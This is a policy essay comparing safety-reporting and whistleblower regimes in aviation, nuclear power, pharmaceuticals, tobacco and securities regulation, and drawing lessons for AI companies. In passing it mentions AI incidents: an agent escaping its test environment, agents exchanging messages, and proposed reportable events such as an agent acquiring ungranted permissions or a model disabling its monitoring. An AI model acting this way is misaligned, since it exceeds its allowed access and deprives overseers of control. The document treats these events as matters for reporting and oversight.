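On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

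The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more if the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, received the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explain what happens to a report:

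1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes a hazard or a mistake, including her own. Her name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They are experienced aviation staff, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.
3. If the hazard needs attention, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix it.
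4. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends her the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts add the most useful reports to a public database without names, and NASA destroys the originals.
6. NASA publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly newsletter and in longer studies.

The stamped strip can protect a pilot who has broken a rule. Suppose she flies at the wrong altitude by mistake. The FAA can't use her report against her, but it may learn of the violation from radar records. It can then formally find that she broke the rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets two conditions. She must have reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it, and she must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

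The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that show that a pilot is incompetent. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, so she should not use the system for those. The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality in any other case.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. It says in its newsletter that it now generally gets over 10,000 a month, though the same newsletter gives 8,846 for February 2026. Pilots sent 69% of those and mechanics 3%. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. Alerts can lead to small improvements. For instance, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that crews had trouble seeing, and the FAA arranged to correct a chart that disagreed with the one its controllers used.

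A high volume of reports matters because a hazard often causes several near misses before it kills anyone. Suppose it causes ten, and crews have a 5% chance of reporting each one. The chance that NASA hears about the hazard before the accident is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If crews have a 20% chance of reporting each one, NASA's chance rises to 89%.

NASA concedes that nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. Some pilots presumably report minor mistakes just to get the waiver, so a large number of reports doesn't prove that staff are especially candid. But the FAA gave up access to the names because it expected to learn more that way, and it has kept the arrangement for fifty years.

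ASRS has limits that matter for AI. NASA can't order anyone to fix anything, and NASA (2017) describes ASRS as a system for learning, not for whistleblowing or holding people to account. Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the FAA and usually a union. These programmes can deal with problems specific to one company, and the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 262 operators that have them. Both ASRS and the airline programmes work best for hazards that people can see in their daily work.

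### What Boeing staff knew about the 737 MAX

Before October 2018, airline pilots could not have reported the most dangerous feature of the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because Boeing had not told them it existed. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. The software could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air.

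On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, a faulty sensor also set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and another 157 people died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

Boeing staff had known about parts of the problem for years. The table draws on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

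| Date | What people at Boeing knew or did | What the FAA and pilots knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, since calling it new might mean more certification work and training | Probably not the reason for the description |
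| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS move the tail more at low speed | Hours later the FAA agreed to drop MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know about the change |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an engineer worried about faulty sensor data, and another asked about repeated activation | The first engineer's concerns did not reach the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing realised that an alert about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most MAX planes | Nothing until after the first crash |

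FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the 2012 test was a clear warning. Boeing cited the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it had no record of giving these documents to the FAA, because the rules didn't require it to.

Boeing also had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA made pilots train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so simulator training might have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

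At least four of the people who knew about the 2012 test were "authorised representatives", Boeing employees who checked designs on the FAA's behalf. None of them told the FAA about the test. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, while the FAA was certifying the MAX, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee got the survey from a whistleblower, which shows that a company can keep such findings to itself.

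One engineer speaking up might not have prevented the crashes, because many of those who knew something didn't know enough or didn't see why it mattered. When the second engineer asked in June 2016 whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. This is roughly what happened in both crashes. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the March 2016 change, later said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken so long to respond.

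Protecting people who speak up has little effect if an engineer sees nothing to report. A rule requiring Boeing to send the FAA all its MCAS test results would probably have done more. Employees could still have helped enforce that rule, since at least four of them would have known if Boeing had left out the 2012 result.

Some staff spoke up inside the company. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the MAX, emailed its general manager that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. He was worried about exhausted workers and rushed production, not MCAS. They met five weeks later, and Pierson says he told the manager that the military would stop production over problems like these. By his account, the manager answered that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production.

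Pilots also failed to pass on warnings to each other. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had dived in the same way, and a third pilot in the cockpit had helped the crew switch off the motor that MCAS was using. The captain later reported some of the warning lights but didn't mention switching off the motor, which had saved them. Like the airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain in 1974, this crew had information that could have helped the next crew.

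The second crash is harder to blame on secrecy about MCAS, because Boeing had told airlines about the software by then. Several American pilots complained about the MAX to ASRS after the first crash, and one called its manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", as The Dallas Morning News reported in March 2019. But the FAA kept secret a December 2018 estimate by its analysts that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

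### The inquiries and the 2020 law

The House committee's report, written by Democratic staff, blamed both Boeing and the FAA and described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen formal interviews, so its facts are easier to trust than its stronger language. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the inspector general also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the process did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

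The two inquiries agree that a company can follow the rules and still leave its regulator unaware of a deadly problem, even when the regulator has thousands of staff and has certified planes for decades.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information in writing, including details of systems that move the flight controls without direct input from a pilot. The act forbids managers to interfere with the representatives and gives the FAA a say in who is appointed as one. It also gave employees of aircraft manufacturers the protection of a federal whistleblower law that had mainly covered airline staff.

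These changes address the right problems, but they came only after 346 deaths and have not solved everything. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The next month, experts convened under the 2020 act reported that Boeing had made its representatives more independent but that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through pay and furlough decisions. The inspector general's online record still lists two of the office's 14 recommendations as open, including one about fitting new technology into old designs, as Boeing did with MCAS.

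AI companies have started to host outside evaluators who, like Boeing's representatives, see confidential work and report on whether it is safe. The evaluators are more independent because the company doesn't employ them or decide their promotions. However, Boeing's representatives could refuse to approve a design on the FAA's behalf, and the evaluators have no comparable power.

### Nuclear workers' right to talk to the regulator

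Since 1978, US federal law has protected nuclear industry staff who report problems. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers employees of plant operators and their contractors. It protects an employee who tells her employer or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about a suspected violation, or who refuses to do something illegal after pointing out the problem. If her employer retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate and compensate her. The burden of proof works as it does under California's section 1102.5.

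The NRC also has a rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7. The Labor Department can help the employee, while the NRC can fine the company or suspend or revoke its operating licence. Losing the licence for a plant worth billions of dollars would hurt the company far more than paying one engineer's lost wages.

The same rule forbids employment agreements that stop or discourage staff from giving the NRC information about possible violations or other matters within its responsibilities. The ban, which the NRC adopted in 1990, also covers settlements of retaliation complaints, because these can also restrict what workers say. In 1987, for example, Joseph Macktal, an electrician who had raised concerns about the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, signed a settlement with his former employer that restricted him from testifying about those concerns.

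This approach suits AI well, because reading a contract takes no nuclear expertise. It is broader than SB 53's contract rule, which covers only certain employees and certain disclosures. It protects communication with the regulator and the employer, but a nuclear company may still try to stop an engineer from telling a newspaper the same thing.

### Millstone

Millstone, a plant with three reactors in Connecticut, shows what can happen when an employee has these protections and the regulator doesn't act. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, noticed that workers refuelling the oldest reactor were moving the whole core of hot fuel into a storage pool, although the plant's safety analysis assumed that they would normally move only about a third. TIME reported in March 1996 that they had sometimes started 65 hours after shutdown instead of waiting the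 required 250. Moving the fuel early shortened the shutdown and saved money.

Galatis spent well over a year trying to persuade his managers and then went to the NRC. According to TIME, NRC staff had known of the practice for about a decade and had not stopped it. In August 1995 he and an advocacy group petitioned the agency to act. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were shut, and the NRC was finding many other problems at the plant. In October it ordered Northeast to hire an independent body to oversee how the company dealt with employees' concerns. Two of the reactors restarted, in 1998 and 1999, and the oldest never did.

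In May 1996 the NRC published a policy statement on the freedom of nuclear employees to raise safety concerns. The NRC asked companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to take concerns to managers or the NRC. It encouraged companies to give employees a way to raise concerns without going through their own manager, and to make sure contractors' staff can speak up too. If an employee alleges retaliation, the NRC said, the company should consider keeping her on full pay while the claim is investigated.

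Millstone was an important reason for the policy but not the only one. The NRC began reviewing its treatment of whistleblowers in 1993, the year it fined Northeast $100,000 over the harassment of another engineer, Paul Blanch, and it had published a draft before Galatis filed his petition. The final version is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking a rule, though retaliation remains illegal.

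I think this example favors letting insiders speak publicly. Galatis went to his managers and then to the NRC, an expert regulator that already knew about the problem. The NRC moved much faster once the petition and the press had made its inaction embarrassing. People who want insiders to report in confidence can still point out that the NRC had the power to keep the reactors shut, and eventually used it.

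### When the regulator's own staff disagree

The NRC's own staff can also dissent formally, through its Differing Professional Opinion programme. An employee who thinks the agency has made a wrong decision about safety can set out her case in writing. A small panel that took no part in the decision then examines her case, and she can propose people for one of its seats. The panel sends its conclusions to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff, and she can ask the NRC to publish the file. A simpler procedure lets staff attach an objection to a document before managers approve it, and the managers must reply in writing.

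Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. The Associated Press had made his dissent public the month before, and the NRC then released the file, so outsiders could compare his reasoning with the panel's.

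Peck didn't get the decision he wanted, but he got a reasoned answer from people other than the ones he was criticising. OpenAI's policy doesn't guarantee its staff anything like this, but an AI company could copy the NRC's process without waiting for a law. The process would help most where staff disagree about how dangerous a model is after looking at the same evidence.

An internal panel still has the weakness that the company would choose most of its members and, unless it invited an outsider, employ all of them. The employee's power to propose one member reduces this problem a little, and publishing the file, with trade secrets removed, would reduce it much more.

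### Secret inspections by other operators

The nuclear examples so far favour openness, but the industry also relies on an institution that keeps its findings from the public. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch and interview people at work, and grade the plant. INPO gives the company its full report but does not publish it. Chief executives hear one another's grades at private meetings, and a bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

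The case for secrecy is that a control-room operator will speak more frankly about a colleague's mistake to a visiting engineer than to someone whose notes will appear in a newspaper. A company is also more likely to ask for harsh criticism if its opponents can't quote that criticism in court. The argument about candour inside AI companies is much the same, but the nuclear industry has acted on it for fifty years.

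In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, on condition that it not release them. Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, had requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The court held that the government could keep information provided voluntarily secret if the provider would not normally make it public. If the court had ordered the NRC to release the reports, INPO might have shared less with the NRC, and the public might have been no better informed.

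American reactors became much more reliable after INPO began work. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by 2000. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from its secrecy. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO had greatly improved safety but depended on the NRC. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, for instance, INPO criticised management for years with little effect. The company replaced its leaders only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

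Confidential inspections also miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through most of the reactor's thick steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. Because INPO's reports are secret, outsiders couldn't easily check whether its inspectors had seen any of the signs.

The nuclear industry keeps frank assessments secret but makes the underlying events public. Operators must report specified events to the NRC within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and the NRC posts most of these notifications on its website. A journalist can therefore find out that a safety pump failed, but not how INPO assessed the person who maintained it. AI companies could likewise publish that an agent had escaped its test environment, while keeping interviews with the engineers who ran the test confidential.

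### What would work for AI

A version of ASRS for AI could start with very little legislation. An independent body could collect accounts of near misses from staff at every frontier company, remove the names and publish the lessons. A report in June 2026 about the messages OpenAI's agents were exchanging might have led other companies to check their own systems.

The waived penalty that American pilots get for reporting, however, would be almost useless to an AI researcher. The FAA can waive the penalty because it would have imposed it. A researcher has no licence to lose and mostly fears her employer, so the promise not to punish her has to come from the company or from a law that binds it. The company would also have to exempt these reports from its confidentiality agreements.

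Anonymity would be harder to protect as well. Thousands of pilots may fly the same route in a year, but perhaps six people took part in a particular test of an unreleased model. Their managers could probably guess who had filed a report even if the body removed every name. The body could combine several reports before publishing, but the lessons would then arrive later, perhaps after the company had replaced the model. There would also be fewer near misses to learn from. If a hazard produces two near misses before a disaster instead of ten, and staff report each with a probability of 20%, the chance of at least one report before the disaster falls from 89% to 36%.

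Agreed definitions of what to report would be fairly easy to copy. A nuclear operator doesn't have to decide whether an unplanned reactor shutdown is worth reporting, because the regulations list it. AI incident laws mostly cover serious harm, so they leave out the kind of near miss that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026. Companies could agree on a list of reportable events without a law. It might include an agent that gets permissions nobody granted it, a model that disables its monitoring, and a launch that goes ahead before a promised test is finished. Not all of these events would be dangerous, but staff would no longer have to prove that an event was dangerous before anyone recorded it.

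Mandatory investigation needs legal powers. When a plane crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates even if the airline and the manufacturer object. It can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its findings. It can't fine anyone, and its conclusions about the cause can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to be candid. METR and Redwood Research had none of the NTSB's powers when they examined the Hugging Face attack, and relied on OpenAI to supply the records.

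A competent regulator takes the longest to build. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at operating plants, and they can enter the control room without the company's permission. No government has anything like this at AI companies. Legislators who want insiders to report only to officials are therefore relying on people who may not yet understand the reports. Until officials have that expertise, the case is stronger for also letting insiders consult independent experts, and for protecting them if they go public after an authority fails to respond. Millstone and the 737 MAX suggest that going public would remain useful as a last resort even with a competent regulator.

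Nuclear operators also have unusual reasons to care about each other's safety. A meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, every operator must also help pay for damage that exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance, and each could owe more than $100 million per reactor. Most were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could help another plant without losing customers to it.

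AI companies share the first of these interests but not the others. A company that learns from a rival's near miss can also use the lesson to catch up, and a rival's scandal may bring it new customers. Legislators could change these incentives by making every frontier company pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. Anthropic would then have a direct financial interest in whether OpenAI's staff felt able to report a problem, and vice versa.

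## What medicines, tobacco and finance show

Airlines and nuclear plants have to collect facts scattered among their staff. Drug and tobacco companies had already gathered the important facts in clinical trials and laboratory reports, but outsiders saw only some of them.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it plans to rely on, including how it will measure success. Later it must submit the results and the raw data, so it can't drop a trial that went badly or switch to a more flattering measure. But doctors mostly learn about drugs from medical journals, where companies and researchers have much more freedom to choose what they report.

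In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared what the FDA knew with what doctors could read. They searched for a journal article about each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which included 12,564 patients in all. If they found none, they asked the company.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, contradicting the FDA | Not published |
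|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A trial counted as questionable if it missed its main goal but did well on several secondary measures. Of the 51 articles, 48 (94%) presented their results as positive, but the FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Eleven articles contradicted the FDA. In the trials they described, the result that the researchers had planned to treat as the main one was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better one.

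Turner and colleagues then measured how well the drugs seemed to work by their effect size, the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. If patients' scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, the drugs beat the placebo by about 2.5 points, but a reader of the journals would have expected 3.3.

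Missing trials account for only part of the exaggeration. In the FDA's data, the effect size was 0.37 for published trials and 0.15 for unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and flattering accounts of the published ones raised it to 0.41. By this rough calculation, about 40% of the exaggeration came from the reporting of trials that any doctor could look up.

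Each of the 12 drugs beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so the study doesn't show that the drugs were useless. They couldn't tell how often a company had held back a paper and how often a journal had rejected one. They also left out articles that pooled several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis, found that only nine of the 74 trials were missing from the literature entirely. That makes the secrecy look less complete, but only 12% of the pooled articles addressed whether the drug worked better than a placebo, and the few pooled articles with negative conclusions were all about safety.

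An employee who felt free to speak might not have exposed this. A researcher who worked on one disappointing trial knew about that trial, and a single disappointing trial is not unusual. Only someone with the full list could see that such trials kept disappearing.

The FDA had the full list, which counts against the view that informing a regulator is enough. The first of these drugs, Prozac, won approval in December 1987, and the comparison appeared in January 2008. For eight of the drugs, Turner's team relied on FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The agency had good evidence for deciding whether to approve each drug, but for twenty years doctors had worse evidence for deciding which patients should take it. AI regulators could likewise be well informed about a model while schools, hospitals and legislators have to judge it from the company's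 publications.

### Registering a test before running it

Congress dealt with part of the problem in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The party responsible for a trial covered by the act must register it on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and must normally post a summary of the results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Anyone can then see that a trial took place and ask about its results, so a company can no longer hide a bad result by keeping quiet about the trial.

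Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* that under 15% of the studies registered on the site that began between January 2017 and January 2023 had to post results under the act. The act leaves out phase 1 trials, the earliest in people, and studies that only observe patients.

Many companies and researchers ignore the law even where it applies. The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered and past their deadline had no results on the site. On March 30 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The law allows severe fines of $10,000, then up to $10,000 a day if the problem continues for more than 30 days, according to JD Supra's *Federal Government Takes Steps Toward Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Requirements*. But the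 FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. When campaigners petitioned the agency to start imposing fines, it refused, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, think most lapses have more mundane causes, such as missed deadlines, staff turnover and companies that no longer exist. Califf and colleagues say that universities comply less well than companies, which gives this explanation some support because a university usually has less money at stake. Whatever the cause, patients still can't see the results. A company that wants to hide a result also benefits when many others are late for innocent reasons.

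But reporting has improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that weren't positive (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs. Published results exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10. Every trial of the two newest drugs was published with conclusions that matched the FDA's.

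Fifteen trials is a small number, and five of the eight failures involved a single drug, vilazodone. The 2007 act may also not be the only reason for the improvement. Leading medical journals had already begun refusing to publish trials that nobody had registered in advance, and lawsuits and bad publicity had made companies more careful. Still, the improvement came after outsiders gained a way to find out which trials existed.

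An AI company could register its safety tests in the same way. Before testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it would publish the date, the method and the score that would count as dangerous, leaving out details that might help an attacker. It would then have to publish the result. Registration would work best for the major tests that a company relies on to decide whether to use or release a model. Staff may run thousands of smaller tests in a week, and a registry of them all would be too long to read.

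The FDA also has leverage that AI regulators mostly lack. Drug companies submit complete data because they can't sell the drug otherwise. An AI company generally doesn't need approval to release a model in the United States or to use one internally, so a registry would depend on fines and on staff who could report missing tests. The record of ClinicalTrials.gov suggests that legislators shouldn't rely on fines alone.

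### Jeffrey Wigand and the tobacco documents

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, ran research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson from 1989 until the company dismissed him in March 1993. He had signed a confidentiality agreement. Later that year the company sued him for discussing his severance terms with a former colleague, and he signed a stricter, lifelong agreement. Marie Brenner wrote in *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996) that he signed it to keep his family's health insurance, which paid for his daughter's treatment.

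In August 1995 Wigand recorded an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. He said that Brown & Williamson's chief executive had lied to Congress about nicotine, that lawyers had altered the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that the company had kept using a flavouring in pipe tobacco after he warned that it might cause cancer. The company denied wrongdoing and attacked his character.

CBS had promised Brown & Williamson nothing, but its lawyers stopped the broadcast because they feared a claim for tortious interference, which means knowingly persuading someone to break a contract with another party. Proving that a story is true is a defense against libel, but it might not have helped CBS here. The company's complaint would have been that Wigand had revealed a secret, which does more damage if it is true. CBS's owners were also about to sell the network for $5.4 billion, and a huge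 lawsuit could have threatened the sale.

On November 12, CBS broadcast a version of the programme without the interview. Later that month Wigand gave much the same account under oath in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco companies. The Wall Street Journal published the transcript in January 1996, and CBS showed the interview on February 4, twelve weeks late. Brown & Williamson had meanwhile sued Wigand, and dropped the case only as part of a wider settlement in 1997.

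A confidentiality agreement can therefore deter people who never signed it. A small newspaper or a podcaster would have had even more reason than CBS to back down. This strengthens the case for voiding such terms, because a reporter can hardly be liable for encouraging someone to break a promise with no legal force. OpenAI's staff have leaked to large newspapers many times since 2024, so the threat of liability doesn't stop every story. It may matter more to the smaller outlets and independent experts whom an employee might approach first.

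Outsiders had known the main danger of smoking for decades before Wigand spoke. In 1950, researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, endorsed that conclusion in 1964. The companies' own documents showed that secrecy mattered more for addiction.

The first large set of papers came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had been sorting documents for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. He secretly copied several thousand pages. In May 1994 someone anonymously sent about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. The company went to court to get the copies back and lost. Glantz and his colleagues described the contents in *The Cigarette Papers* (1996).

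In July 1963, Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The company considered giving its nicotine research to a committee that was reviewing the evidence on smoking for the Surgeon General, but decided not to. In January 1964 the committee called smoking a habit, not an addiction. No Surgeon General officially called nicotine addictive until 1988, and in April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, still told Congress they believed nicotine wasn't addictive.

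So a senior lawyer at one company reached the right answer about 25 years before the government did. Nobody can say how many people would have avoided smoking if the committee had seen the research. Smokers in 1964 already had good reason to stop, and many carried on. But if legislators had thought of cigarettes as a way to deliver an addictive drug, they might have treated them quite differently, especially those sold to teenagers.

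The documents, which included a memo by Brown & Williamson's own lawyer, were much harder to discredit than Wigand. The company hired investigators to look into his past and circulated a long dossier about him, and a reader who knew nothing else might well have doubted him.

Williams also broke his duty of confidentiality and took documents that weren't his, much as Linwei Ding later did at Google. A rule that treated all copying as theft would have kept Yeaman's memo secret for longer. The memo might still have come out, because states were suing the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and courts were ordering the companies to produce their files. In 1998 settlements, the companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and to put millions of documents in public archives.

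The tobacco papers also support the argument that people hide things when they expect exposure. In 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer proposed labelling some of the company's research "deadwood" and shipping it out of the country. He was worried about lawsuits, and Williams had not yet started copying documents. A rule against leaks would not have made the company keep better records, though a legal duty to preserve test results might have.

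### Rule 21F-17

In finance, regulators have acted against the contracts themselves. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created a whistleblower programme at the SEC, the agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. People whose tips lead to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money.

A year later the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such a person. The SEC also treats the wording of an agreement as a breach of the rule, even if the company never uses it.

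In 2015, the SEC brought its first case over the wording of an agreement, against the engineering firm KBR. KBR had required witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's permission. The SEC acknowledged in *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) that it knew of nobody whom this had stopped from coming forward, but it fined KBR anyway because of the "potential chilling effect".

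Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC can prove a violation from the contract alone, so it doesn't have to count the people who kept quiet. If it had to produce a silenced witness, it would almost never win, and the most effective gags would be the least likely to be punished.

| Company | Year | Who signed | What was wrong | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations | They needed the legal department's permission to talk to outsiders | $130,000 |
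| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Hundreds of clients | They could answer the SEC's questions but not approach it themselves | $18 million |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | About 148 departing staff | They could report to the SEC but gave up any reward | $148,000 |

The J.P. Morgan case concerned customers rather than staff. From 2020 to 2023 the firm asked clients to sign a confidential release when it paid them more than $1,000 to settle a complaint, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). The release let clients answer the SEC's inquiries but didn't expressly let them volunteer information, and the SEC held that this was a breach, as Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024) explains. The distinction matters because the SEC can't ask about a problem it doesn't know exists.

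Foot Locker's agreement told departing staff that they were free to file complaints with the SEC and help with investigations, but made them give up any money they might receive for doing so. In *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC found that even this impeded them. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted it, but had missed some of its templates.

The case was the first of its kind that the SEC had brought under Paul Atkins, after many under its previous chair, Gary Gensler, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). This continued enforcement matters because a rule that only one chair was willing to enforce wouldn't reassure an employee who is deciding whether to report.

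The fines are mostly small. Foot Locker paid about $1,000 for each person who signed. J.P. Morgan was an exception, paying tens of thousands of dollars per client. For most large companies, the fine matters less than the publicity and the need to rewrite their contracts. Other companies' lawyers also read these orders closely.

### The complaint about OpenAI

In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyers followed up on July 1 with a letter to Gensler, which Senator Chuck Grassley's office passed to the Washington Post. The whistleblowers made four main allegations:

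- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret, although the agreements broke the law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

They asked the SEC to inspect every agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell current and former staff that they were free to report. Grassley then wrote to Sam Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

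OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. That removal did not cover people who had signed in earlier years, who were the main subject of the complaint. In August, Altman said the company had voided those terms for current and former staff.

The complaint remains confidential, so outsiders can judge only parts of it. The exit release that leaked in May 2024 let people give information to government agencies, so the allegation about needing consent presumably concerned other agreements, such as the ones staff signed when they joined. The allegation about rewards looks stronger now. If OpenAI's staff did sign away their rewards, the company did what Foot Locker did, and the SEC has since confirmed that it considers this a breach.

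The rule applies to any "person", so it covers OpenAI even though it is privately owned. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over a similar waiver.

The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers' lawyer said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but it wasn't clear whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC doesn't usually announce when it closes a case without charges, so it may have dropped this one long ago. It may also still be working on it, since it generally has five years to seek a fine, and its Foot Locker order came almost two years after the company stopped using its clause in June 2024.

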